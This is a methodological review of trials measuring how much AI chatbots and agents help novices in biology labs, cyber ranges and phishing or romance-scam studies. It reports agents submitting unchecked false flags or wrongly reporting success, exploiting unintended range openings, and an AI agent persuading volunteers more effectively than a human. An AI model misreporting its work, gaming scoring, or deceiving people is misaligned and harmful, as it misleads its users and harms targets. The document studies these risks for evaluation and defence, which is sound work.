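Here n is the number of people per arm, p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI, and the two constants correspond to a one-sided 5% threshold and a 90% chance of detection. With the planned rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, the formula gives about 72 people per arm, close to the 75 that the organisers chose. With a control rate of 6.6% and a doubling of the odds, it gives about 430 per arm, or 860 novices in total, which is more than any laboratory is likely to supervise for eight weeks.

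The few successes also came disproportionately from the same people. In the internet arm, nine participants produced the virus, 14 assembled the DNA, and five did both. If the two skills were unrelated, about two people would be expected to do both. In the chatbot arm, 14 produced the virus, 12 assembled the DNA, and four did both, where about two would again be expected. The numbers are small, but the main outcome seems to have depended heavily on how many exceptionally able people each arm happened to contain.

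A main outcome that more people could reach would have been better. The organisers had registered an intermediate milestone for each task. In the cell-growing task, 64.5% of the internet arm and 75.3% of the chatbot arm reached it, but in the later tasks the rates were only between 9% and 29%. Future organisers could place the milestones earlier, or count the steps each person completes. Either change would make the outcome less realistic, because a half-finished workflow harms nobody, but it would let the trial detect a moderate effect.

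### Success thresholds that changed along the way

The organisers changed four rules after they had registered the trial.

| Rule | Change | When | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring volumes | An error of up to 10%, instead of 5%, became enough to move on | Day 2 | Few people passed at first |
| Assembling DNA | The minimum quantity fell from 5 micrograms to 1 | Before anyone submitted a sample | The supplied kit had a limited capacity |
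| Producing the virus | The required amount fell to a fifth of the original | After the trial, before unblinding | Participants had received only small volumes of DNA |
| Main statistical test | A test for small samples replaced one for large samples | Before unblinding | Too few people had succeeded |

Unblinding is when the analysts learn which arm each participant was in. Suppose that 20 participants had fallen between the old and new thresholds for the virus, 15 of them in the chatbot arm. An analyst who knew this could lower the threshold to create an uplift or leave it alone to hide one, but an analyst who saw only 20 anonymous samples could do neither on purpose. The change is therefore legitimate. The stated reason for it is also good, because the original threshold might have failed people for a shortage that the organisers had caused.

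But a change made before unblinding can still alter what success means. In the chatbot arm, 14 people met the new final standard for the virus, while only 10 reached the task's milestone, which measured how many cells had taken up the DNA. At least four people therefore met the final standard without reaching the milestone, which was supposed to be easier. When organisers lower a threshold, they should also report the results under the old one, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of threshold.

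Most such changes can be avoided if someone completes every task beforehand with exactly the supplies participants will get, as a technician did in the Los Alamos pilot. This would matter even more with an agent, which may follow the supplied equipment's manual precisely and fail because of a problem that an experienced technician would work around without noticing.

### The Los Alamos pilot and the problem of helpful observers

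Romero-Severson and colleagues gave their ten participants a much shorter task, which took about three days. On the first attempt, one of the five people in the internet group finished, compared with three of the five in the chatbot group. After a second attempt, three people in the internet group and four in the chatbot group had finished. Mass spectrometry confirmed the protein for two of those three and three of those four.

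Groups of five are too small to detect anything but a very large difference. By Fisher's exact test, one group would need at least four more successes than the other to reach p < 0.05, so even zero successes against three would not be significant. The researchers acknowledge this and present the study as a pilot.

The help that participants received is the more instructive problem. When someone was stuck, an expert offered help, for example with writing another prompt, and anyone who reached a dead end got brief guidance before trying again. The researchers wanted everyone to complete as much of the procedure as possible, but the arm that fails more often has more people who need help.

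In the pilot, four people in the internet group failed the first attempt, and two of them finished on the second. Two people in the chatbot group failed the first attempt, and one finished on the second. Half of those who failed in each group finished on the second attempt, yet U fell from 3.0 (60% in the chatbot group against 20% in the internet group) to 1.3 (80% against 60%). The help also made the second attempts hard to compare. Two people in the internet group appear to have resumed from the second day of the procedure, while everyone else who tried again started from the beginning.

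Helping participants with their prompts distorts the trial in a different way. It makes the chatbot group resemble novices with an expert beside them, whereas the attacker in the researchers' threat model works alone. With an agent, even a small intervention could have this effect. For example, the trial should test whether participants notice that the agent seems to be repeating itself, so an observer should not point this out to them.

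Observers still have to step in when something is unsafe. The organisers can write down the permitted reasons for intervening in advance, and log the time and wording of every intervention. When participants are merely stuck, the organisers can give them all the same help by using starting points like those in the dummy-records example.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue more radically, from their own experience, that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers should instead describe in detail how participants work with the AI. Their observations were useful. For example, participants complained that the chatbot's long answers slowed them down, which a completion rate would not reveal. But random assignment exists to deal with differences between people, and an AI company cannot learn from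 description alone whether its model made success more likely. Active Site collected both statistical and descriptive evidence.

The researchers also suggest that the size of the AI group should be about 1 divided by the probability that an attacker gives up after a failed attempt. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, the group should contain at least 100 people. They reason that the trial should be able to detect a success that happens 1% of the time. However, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one such success, and a 95% chance requires about 300 people.

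### Laboratory studies by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic ran an even smaller trial in 2024, described in its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people carried out basic laboratory protocols, some with a version of the company's Claude model and some with only the internet. The company saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone in both groups did surprisingly well.

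Anthropic took this as a hint that tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people rarely write down, may hold novices back less than many experts believe. The later Active Site results support this for growing cells, which more than half of the internet arm managed, but not for the harder tasks. The low success rates on those tasks may have little to do with tacit knowledge, though, because assembling DNA required participants to choose the right fragments and reagents before starting the lab work. After its pilot, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio. This was apparently the Active Site trial, which both organizations funded.

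The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run its own laboratory studies but published few details. In one study, people without a scientific background wrote experimental protocols for recovering a virus. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts their odds of writing a feasible protocol with a leading model at 4.7 times the odds with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Odds ratios like this one overstate U unless success is rare. If 20% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, the model group's rate would be 54%, and U would be 2.7.

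The participants in that study wrote protocols but did not carry them out. Graders scored each protocol from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 meant it lacked something essential. The institute then chose some of the protocols and had them tested in a real laboratory to check the scores. This is a sensible compromise between a planning study and a full trial, because trained staff can test a protocol without exposing a novice to any risk. The test shows whether the instructions work when skilled people follow them, but a novice needs more than working instructions.

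UK AISI also reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks when they had a language model, and that those who consulted it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The institute published no participant numbers or control-group results for this finding, so it does not establish that the model improved performance. Persistent people may both ask more questions and do better work. The Active Site organisers looked for the same pattern in cell culture and could not confirm it. They estimated a slightly positive association between heavier use and success, with an odds ratio of 1.39, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73.

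The published laboratory trials suggest that chatbots of 2024 and 2025 gave novices at most a modest advantage. These systems are now old, and none of them could act in the laboratory. The Active Site organisers warn against using their result to estimate the effect of tools that automate laboratory work.

### When an agent runs the equipment

SecureBio, the biosecurity group that took part in the computer-based novice study, has tested a language model on a real laboratory robot, which follows a program to move measured amounts of liquid between containers. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* reports that the group first had models and biologists with doctorates write such programs on a computer. All the models did better than the median expert, and two recent ones made no errors in any run. The experts' weakness was often in programming rather than biology.

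In June 2025 the group moved the task into the laboratory, using OpenAI's o4-mini-high model. A human assistant gave the model the kit's instructions, the positions of the materials and webcam photographs of the robot's work surface. The model wrote a program, and the assistant passed any error messages back to it for correction. Once the program produced no more error messages, the robot ran it without further changes. Sequencing confirmed that all three runs assembled the DNA correctly.

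Three successes out of three are encouraging but compatible with a true success rate as low as about 30%. The experiment had no comparison group, so it does not measure uplift, but it shows that a model could take over a step that requires careful handwork while a person mainly observed for it and relayed messages. Even that help may be unnecessary, since the WetRobo agent completed its much simpler task without it.

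This suggests dividing the work in an agent-assisted arm differently than in the Active Site trial. The participant would state the goal, load the robot with the materials the agent asks for, and handle whatever the agent cannot reach. The agent would write the programs, examine the photographs and decide what to try next. A fixed camera would take photographs regularly, so participants could not forget to show the model what was happening, as many apparently did in 2025.

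The first difficulty is to keep the effect of the agent apart from the effect of the robot. Consider an invented trial with four groups:

| | No robot | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% succeed | 25% succeed |
| Agent | 20% succeed | 50% succeed |

If the organisers compared only the internet group without a robot and the agent group with one, they would report a U of 5.0. But the robot alone multiplies success by 2.5, and the agent doubles it among people with the same equipment. The control arm therefore needs the same robot, the manufacturer's manual and software, and as much time as its participants want to learn them. An organiser who can run only two groups should decide whether both get a robot based on the threat model. An amateur working at home probably doesn't have one, while someone with access to a university laboratory might.

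A robot also makes the AI-alone condition worth running. SecureBio's experiment comes close to such a run. For a fair comparison, the organisers would have to limit the assistant to a short list of actions, such as placing a named container in a named position, taking a photograph and copying an error message. An assistant who notices two misplaced tubes and quietly swaps them has contributed skill, so the run no longer measures what the agent can do alone.

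The robot's records would help with scoring because they show which liquid went where, in what amount and when. If the robot did exactly what the program specified and the result was still wrong, the organisers can rule out handling errors, and the cause was probably the plan or the materials. These causes are much harder to distinguish when novices do the pipetting.

How much all this would raise success rates is uncertain, because manual work was not the only obstacle in 2025. More than three quarters of the participants in Active Site's internet arm learned to measure small volumes accurately, yet fewer than a fifth assembled the DNA. Choosing the fragments and materials, which people do at a computer, may have been harder. An agent with search and software tools could help a great deal with these choices, or it could carry out a wrong design faster. UK AISI found that the models it had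 tested by late 2025 could retrieve the necessary sequences but struggled to design a whole plasmid. Newer models have probably improved, so organisers would have to measure the success rate again in a pilot.

A biosafety committee usually considers what people intend to do with the materials, but with an agent it has to consider anything the equipment could do with them, because nobody knows in advance which program the agent will write. This makes safety review harder, but a liquid-handling robot can combine only what is within its reach. If 12 containers stand on its work surface, there are 66 possible pairs and 220 possible sets of three, few enough for an expert to check for dangerous combinations before the trial begins. The organisers would also have to remove the products of each task before the next one starts, or an agent could join steps that the design had deliberately kept apart.

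### Chemistry

Far less has been published about harmless stand-ins for chemical work. There appears to be no public trial comparing how novices with and without AI carry out a chemical synthesis in the laboratory. Most of the published work tests written answers. UK AISI has compared models with specialists on more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions, on writing protocols, and on finding faults in experiments, including from photographs of glassware. These tests measure the quality of a model's advice, but nobody has shown how much that advice helps a novice doing the physical work. Active Site says its method could extend to chemical synthesis.

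A chemical surrogate would have one statistical advantage, because the organisers can measure the quantity and purity of the product instead of recording only success or failure. With the same error rates as in the Active Site plan, a trial needs about 69 people per arm to detect a difference of half a standard deviation in yield, far fewer than the 430 that a rare yes-or-no outcome can require. The advantage shrinks if most novices produce nothing, because many zero yields provide little information about how much the AI helped.

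Finding a suitable stand-in is harder in chemistry than in biology. Much of the difficulty of making a toxic chemical may lie in not poisoning oneself, which a harmless substitute doesn't test. A novice who easily makes the substitute might therefore not survive making the original. The procedure can also be dangerous even when the product is harmless, because solvents burn and a mistake can produce fumes that the correct reaction would not. The Los Alamos group's strict safety standard requires every likely mistake to be safe as well, which excludes many ordinary teaching experiments.

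Disclosure is another obstacle. A paper that describes growing cells and measuring RNA reveals little about any particular threat, because thousands of laboratories do both routinely. But a chemical surrogate may have to imitate one specific reaction to be worth testing, and readers could then learn from its description which reaction matters. This may be one reason why so little is public. Organisers could avoid part of the problem by testing general skills, such as following a temperature closely or purifying a product, instead of the specific reaction. They would also need reviewers who know chemistry, since a biosafety committee mainly judges risks from organisms.

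## Cyber ranges for novices and their agents

A cyber range is a network of vulnerable machines built so that people and agents can carry out attacks without touching real systems. Participants can perform most of an attack there, rather than isolated steps. Tests on ranges have shown that AI agents can now complete long attacks by themselves, but not how much of that ability a novice can use.

### How to build and score a range

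The organisers first decide what the attacker wants, for example the contents of a database. They then install machines with known weaknesses so that at least one route leads to that target. These are usually virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, so a few physical servers can hold a whole office network and every participant can have an identical copy.

The organisers hide a flag at the goal, and often at points along the way. A flag is a long random string that works like the codes in the dummy-records example. IARPA (2025), a research agency of the US intelligence community, describes such a range for human participants. Each person started at a workstation with the necessary tools and searched the network for a flag. Participants could not reach the internet or install other tools. Every challenge had an intended route, but participants were free to find another.

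In an uplift trial, cutting off the internet would also take away the control arm's search engine. The organisers could keep the range disconnected and give every participant a second computer for searching the web.

The simplest way to give partial credit is to count completed steps, but some steps are much harder than others. In the tests that UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes, the best run on a 32-step range completed 22 steps, or 69%. A human expert would have needed about 6 hours for those steps and 14 hours for the whole attack, so by expert time the run was only 43% complete. A weighted score takes this into account:

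score = (h₁x₁ + h₂x₂ + … + hₙxₙ) / (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)

Here hᵢ is the time an expert needs for step i, and xᵢ is 1 if the participant completed that step and 0 otherwise. Expert time is an imperfect weight because an agent may find a step easy even if it takes an expert a long time, so the organisers should also report the number of steps completed.

Both scores are valid only if participants follow the intended route, so someone who reaches the database by a shortcut should get full marks even without capturing the flags along the way.

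Before testing any AI, the organisers can check whether skilled people do better on the range than unskilled ones. If they don't, the range can hardly show whether AI makes up for a lack of skill. In another experiment that IARPA (2025) published, 20 participants attacked a simulated company network over two days, and the more skilled made more progress.

### Single puzzles and whole networks

Much of the earlier research used capture-the-flag puzzles, which typically contain one weakness in one program or machine. The solver knows that the weakness exists and that finding the flag ends the task. On a multi-step range, the attacker also has to work out which machines matter, remember findings from hours earlier and recover from dead ends. UK AISI tests models on both formats. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the "narrow" tasks test particular skills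 in self-contained setups, while the ranges require sustained planning and execution.

Small weaknesses matter more in a long chain of steps. If an agent had one try at each of 32 steps and succeeded 95% of the time, it would complete the chain in only 19% of runs (0.95³² ≈ 0.19). At 99% per step, it would complete the chain in 72% of runs. Real agents can retry after a failure, so these figures are not predictions, but they help explain how a modest gain in reliability can take agents from almost never finishing a range to finishing it routinely.

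Help Net Security's *HTB AI Range benchmarks the safety and limits of autonomous security agents* (2025) reports that AI teams solved 19 of 20 easy challenges in an April 2025 competition run by Hack The Box, a security training company. People did far better than the AI teams on the last, multi-step challenges.

### The UK AI Security Institute's results

UK AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones and Cooling Tower. The Last Ones imitates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. UK AISI has estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, compared with 14 hours in its earlier paper. The agent starts with access to the network and has to copy sensitive data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the range's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, and an agent earns credit for each one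 it reaches. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system and has seven steps.

None of the first seven models that UK AISI tested, released between August 2024 and February 2026, finished either range. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of The Last Ones and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. This takes no technical skill, so a novice with money can buy the same improvement as an expert. Trial organisers should therefore base the token budget on what the attacker in the threat model could afford.

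Later models began to finish ranges. The table combines UK AISI's May update with the first results for two models, reported in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The December results, from a third range called Zero Energy, come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Announced | Model | Range | Runs that reached the goal |
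|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 2 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
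| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

Ten runs are enough to show that a model can finish a range but too few to rank similar models. The change from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions of Mythos Preview could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.37 by Fisher's exact test). The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence that the newer version was stronger.

Zero Energy is a harder test because its designers did not build in a route to the goal. It imitates a company that does sensitive research and has stronger security than the earlier ranges had. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that UK AISI spent five months building it and expected no model released in 2026 to solve it. But a router error gave the models more initial access than the designers intended. The institute's review had missed the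 error, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

An error like this could distort a trial with novices, because people working by hand might never notice the opening, while an agent that checks everything probably would. The agent-assisted arm would then succeed through a flaw that was never part of the threat model. Organisers can reduce this risk by having the strongest available agent attack the range before any participant arrives, then studying the routes it took.

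Time limits are another difficulty. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. More than half of such runs would have run out of time in the RAND trial's eight-hour sessions. A trial on a range this long would have to let the agent work overnight and have participants check on it, which is probably also how a real attacker would use it.

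None of these tests included a novice, and UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. It also switched off the models' safeguards for Zero Energy. But an attacker may not need to defeat safeguards, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's controls. UK AISI found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out less than seven months earlier.

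### RAND's trial with chatbots

RAND's trial for UK AISI ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Aguirre and colleagues gave about half of the 157 participants access to AI tools, and the rest worked without them. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and two versions of Claude. The challenges covered networks, operating systems and software flaws, and formed three attack chains of different difficulty. The researchers compared novices with more technical participants, since AI might help one group more than the other.

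AI access mostly had no statistically significant effect on completing a whole chain. On the easiest chain, it raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues see this as limited evidence that AI narrows the skill gap, as it has in other kinds of work.

"Limited" is an accurate description. If, for illustration, each arm had 39 novices, and 20% succeeded without AI and 38% with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −2 to 38 points. The 13-point gap between novices and technical participants would be even less certain, with a margin of error of nearly 30 points. These results are compatible with a large benefit for novices or with none.

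Aguirre and colleagues call novices' early gains "onboarding" uplift and distinguish it from "execution" uplift, which would help throughout the attack. This matters for safeguards because an AI company that wants to prevent onboarding uplift has to watch for beginners' questions that look harmless.

The two kinds of uplift are hard to separate in the data, though. Suppose 50 of 100 novices pass the first question without AI, and 10 of those 50 finish the chain. AI helps another 30 pass the first question, but they are weaker than the first 50, and only 3 of them finish. The completion rate among people who pass the first question falls from 20% (10 of 50) to 16% (13 of 80), although AI has made nobody worse at the later questions. In a real trial, the same effect could hide a small execution benefit. The fixed starting points in the dummy-records example avoid this problem because everybody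 attempts every stage.

The results on speed have a similar weakness. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. Both figures leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled some slow novices to finish, their long times would make the AI arm look slower. A fairer comparison would show the share of all participants in each arm who had finished by each hour.

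### RAND's re-test with agents

Sperisen and colleagues tried Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on the same challenges, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. It solved each challenge in under an hour, and the models cost less than $20 for all the challenges combined. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of cybersecurity.

From this, Sperisen and colleagues conclude that people without cyber expertise can now do the same if they can install Claude Code. The re-test shows that the agent needed no expert instructions. But researchers ran the agent, and they did not randomly assign novices to use it. They also assumed successful installation, though they acknowledged that some non-technical users may still find it daunting.

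A novice could fail in ways that a researcher would not. The researchers knew that every challenge had a solution, so they had a reason to let the agent continue when it seemed lost. They could also recognise a frozen process. A novice might close the program too early, or believe an agent that wrongly reports success. The agent might also refuse more often on an ordinary account, since refusals had already slowed some participants in the first trial.

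These obstacles would have to be very large to overturn the conclusion. Suppose that 70% of novices get the agent running, that it solves the challenge for 90% of them, and that 80% of those recognise and submit the answer. The overall success rate would be

0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.50

Nearly everyone in the original trial failed the harder chains, with or without a chatbot, so a success rate of 50%, or even 20%, would be a large uplift. The claim that an agent would help novices seems well supported, but the claim that any novice could do what the researchers did does not.

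A direct test would need few people. If nobody in the control arm succeeds and the true success rate with an agent is 50%, a trial with 20 people in each arm has about a 99% chance of finding a difference at p < 0.05. By contrast, detecting a doubling of rare successes in the laboratory would require a trial of 860 novices. The participants should start with an ordinary laptop and no agent installed, and the organisers should time the installation separately, so that the trial shows how many people fail before the attack begins.

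### Resetting the machines between runs

Sperisen and colleagues treat the leftover progress that one AI model exploited in the re-test as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired. In a trial, such leftovers could also badly distort the count of successes. If 20 people attack the same server one after another and the third breaks in, the remaining 17 may only have to use what the third left behind. The organisers would then count up to 18 successes but have evidence of only one break-in from a clean start.

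The error can also create a false difference between the arms. If the agent-assisted participants come later in the day, they will inherit more progress than the control arm. Even with a random order, leftover progress would make every later participant look more capable than they are.

Organisers can fix this by saving a copy of the whole network before the trial and restoring it for each run. Restarting the machines is not enough, because files and changed settings survive a restart. The restored network needs new flags, and the organisers can compare its files with the saved copy before the run begins. Any service that several networks share, such as file storage, also needs to be restored for each run, or each participant needs a separate copy.

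The agent's stored state needs resetting as well, since some agents keep notes between sessions and a participant's account may store earlier conversations. If a participant attempts several challenges, the threat model should determine whether the notes carry over, because a real attacker could keep them. No participant should inherit another participant's notes.

A run can also end because the range breaks. One of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy stopped because of an infrastructure problem, so the reported result is 11 successes in 11 completed runs. Counting the interrupted run as a failure would give 92%. Excluding it is reasonable if the agent didn't cause the problem, but agents can crash a range themselves. The organisers need a rule for interrupted runs before the trial begins, and whoever applies it should not know which trial arm the run belongs to.

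### Adding defenders

Most public ranges contain passive targets, which do nothing when attacked. These ranges are losing their ability to distinguish between skill levels. *Skill or Shortcut?* (Kearns, Jones and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in picoCTF, a global hacking competition that Carnegie Mellon University runs for students and independent learners. In 2026 the top 50 teams tied after solving every challenge. More than 18% of entrants solved a hard challenge, up from 5% to 7% in earlier years.

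The result on Zero Energy shows that making passive targets harder helps only briefly, which strengthens the case for the active defenders that Sperisen and colleagues recommend. An agent that succeeds by trying thousands of things quickly may do very well on a passive range but set off every alarm on a defended one.

Sperisen and colleagues warn that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. In a trial like RAND's, with 157 people working eight hours each, having one defender watch each participant would take 1,256 defender hours and cost about $126,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Using one defender for every four participants would reduce the cost to about $31,000, but a defender busy with one attack might miss another.

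The assignment of defenders can also skew the results by chance. If the best defender happens to face mostly agent-assisted participants, the agent will look weaker than it is. The organisers can assign defenders at random and have each face participants from both arms. It is hard to keep defenders from guessing which arm a participant is in, because an agent works much faster than a novice, but written rules for when to block a participant would limit the effect of those guesses.

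Human competitions already have this format. *Understanding Human Behavior in Cyber Operations* (Savin, Asseri and colleagues, 2023) studied a Hack The Box game in which two teams of four protected their own systems while attacking the other team's. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put AI agents into both roles at once. It also required the defenders to keep their services available, because a defender could otherwise win by switching everything off.

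An AI defender would cost less than a human one and could respond to every participant in the same way. But the trial would then measure one AI system against another, and the result could change when either system is updated.

UK AISI announced in May 2026 that it would add active defences to its ranges. Zero Energy has automatic protection software on its machines but no security team to respond to attacks. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre therefore cautioned that the result does not show that a model could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports.

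As a cheaper intermediate design, the organisers can install ordinary monitoring software, let nobody respond, and record when each alarm goes off. Suppose the first clear alarm comes after two hours and the participant takes the data after five. A firm that reacts within an hour would probably have stopped the attack, while one that checks its alarms the next morning would not. The organisers could report the success rate for several reaction times from a single set of runs. These rates would overstate the value of defence if attackers can adapt to a response, and they ignore the false alarms that distract real security teams. Still, the design would show whether agents succeed only because nobody is watching.

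### How novices use and supervise agents

The novice in Schachner's mixed-methods case study was one of its two authors, a computer science student with about six years of experience running computer systems but almost none in security. Over nearly a year, she practised with the framework and then attempted five challenges from an Austrian national competition. The study compared her results with the answers of 29 people who had tried the same competition.

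She solved four of the five challenges. One took her 4 hours, while the others who solved it averaged 7.7. Another took her 7 hours, against an average of 1.8. The framework could not operate a standard analysis tool on that challenge, so she had to do part of the work by hand. She failed the remaining challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts.

These comparisons are weak. The 29 people reported their own times, and only four of them provided solve data for each of the two hardest challenges. She also had far more technical experience than the novices in most threat models. She had to step in when the agent failed, which is more useful to know than how her times compared. The agent ran mostly on Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now old, and newer agents probably need such help less often. A trial should log each time a participant does something the agent couldn't, because the uplift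 will be smaller for people who lack the technical background to do the same.

Competitions provide much larger samples, but the entrants choose whether to use AI. In a Hack The Box contest in November 2025, teams with AI solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of teams without it, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69. These ratios don't establish how much AI helped, or that it helped weaker teams more, because the teams with AI may have been better to begin with. In a later Hack The Box contest, 17 of the top 25 teams used agents, while most of the weaker teams did not.

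The picoCTF logs are more informative about supervision. In 2026, Kearns and colleagues saw automated scans of the competition environment and wrong answers arriving faster than any person could type. In several cases, the entrants seem to have used agents they could not fully supervise. Some wrote to the organisers to contest their disqualification, explaining that their agents had found false flags on outside websites and submitted them without checking. Kearns and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and mostly qualitative, so it does not show how common the behaviour was.

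Trial organisers should expect the same behaviour from novices, who have even less ability to judge what an agent is doing. The system that receives the flags should sit outside the network under attack, so that an agent can't reach the stored answers or disrupt scoring for everyone else. Long random flags make guessing useless, but too many guesses can still overload the system. A limit on submissions prevents this, and it should be the same for both arms and high enough to allow for honest mistakes.

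The scoring system should also not help participants catch their agent's mistakes. When it rejects an incorrect flag, the participant learns that the agent was wrong, which a real attacker might not discover until much later. The organisers could instead accept each submission without comment and reveal the results only at the end. Participants who trust a false report would then fail, as they might in a real attack. The number of such failures would show how much less novices can achieve with an agent because they can't check its work.

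## People, companies and suppliers as staged targets

A cyber range can reproduce every computer in an office, but it doesn't include the people who work there. Many attacks depend on a person who clicks a link, sends money or ships a parcel. A trial of such an attack needs a staged target, meaning a person, company, account or supplier that stands in for the victim or accomplice.

The organisers can invent the target, such as a fictional firm with test accounts. They can also recruit people who agree to be targets and know that some kind of test may come, or test a real organisation with its owner's permission.

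| Target | Realism | Consent | Legal exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | Low for tasks that involve people, because nobody is there to become suspicious | Nobody to ask, unless an outsider mistakes the firm for a real one | Low while everything stays on the organisers' own systems |
| Consenting person | Real reactions, but from people who expect something | Each person agrees, often without knowing the full purpose | Moderate, mainly over personal data |
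| Real, with the owner's permission | High | The owner agrees, but employees and customers may know nothing | High, because the permission covers only what the owner controls |

An invented target is good enough when the outcome depends on a machine. The firm with dummy records needs no staff, because the organisers can tell from the planted records whether the theft succeeded. But they could not learn much about fraud this way, because if a language model played the firm's receptionist, the success rate would mostly depend on how gullible they had made the receptionist.

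### A click in place of a stolen password

Phishing messages try to trick people into opening a link or revealing a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient. The most cautious studies tell people what they are looking at. Subjects in *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) knew the messages were fictional and AI-generated, and rated how convincing they were. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) also relied on ratings, because its researchers saw substantial ethical problems in measuring how well the messages worked on their targets. Ratings are a weak substitute for that measurement, because people read a message more carefully when judging it than when clearing an inbox.

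In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) recruited 101 volunteers through flyers and university mailing lists, randomly divided them into four groups and sent them emails to see whether they would click. The volunteers expected "targeted marketing emails" and did not know that the researchers were tracking clicks. A click led only to a survey.

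In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested 7,741 people at a university. They ran the experiment as part of the university's phishing-awareness training and coordinated it with the administration, the security team and the data protection office. The table shows the share of recipients who clicked in each study.

| Message | 101 volunteers | 7,741 university recipients |
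|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Personalised by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Personalised by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |

In both studies, recipients clicked on personalised AI messages more often than generic ones, 4.5 times as often among the volunteers and about 2.6 times as often at the university. But the click rates differed greatly between the studies. The volunteers had signed up to receive emails from a study, which gave them a reason to open and trust one. This probably explains part of the gap, though the studies also used different models and messages. A click rate from volunteers is therefore a poor guide to how many strangers would click.

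Findings also differ on whether AI matches human experts. Heiding and colleagues conclude that it does, but with about 25 people per group, the margin of error for the difference is nearly 28 percentage points either way. Their experts also wrote a single email for their whole group, while the AI wrote a separate one for each person. A formatting mistake stretched the link over much of the text in 11 of the 24 expert emails, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Among the other 13, about five did (38%). At the university, people who wrote individual messages by hand did more than twice as well as the AI. Czybik and colleagues used open models on their own computers, without much tuning, so they regard their AI result as a lower bound.

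A click is a fair stand-in for the first step of a phishing attack but a poor one for the theft itself, because the victim usually still has to type in a password, and somebody who clicked out of curiosity may close the page. To measure something closer to the theft, the organisers could add a fake login page that records whether a person started typing but discards the text.

### Trust and money

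Longer frauds depend on a relationship, which a single message cannot test. In a romance-baiting scam, criminals build an emotional bond with a victim over weeks or months, then steer them towards a fake investment. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) simulated the middle of this process over seven days. Volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a university employee with six hours of training, and the other was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app. The agent succeeded with 46% of volunteers and the human partner with 18%.

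Only 22 people completed the study, so these figures represent about 10 installations of the agent's app and 4 of the human partner's. Each volunteer dealt with both partners, so the comparison depends only on those who installed one partner's app but not the other's. An exact test gives a statistically significant result (p ≈ 0.03) only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's. If none of them did, p is about 0.18. The human partner recommended a puzzle game and the agent a productivity tool, each with a different pretext, so some volunteers may have found one app more useful. The evidence that volunteers trusted the agent more is stronger (p = 0.007 for the overall trust score).

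Installing the app imitates the moment when a victim installs the fake investment platform, but it costs nothing, so Gressel and colleagues do not treat the 46% as a prediction of how many people would lose money. According to their interviews with 145 insiders, scam gangs hand a victim over to senior staff for the financial stage, while the junior staff who make up 87% of the workforce only build trust. For an agent doing the junior work, the trust score may therefore be a better measure than app installs.

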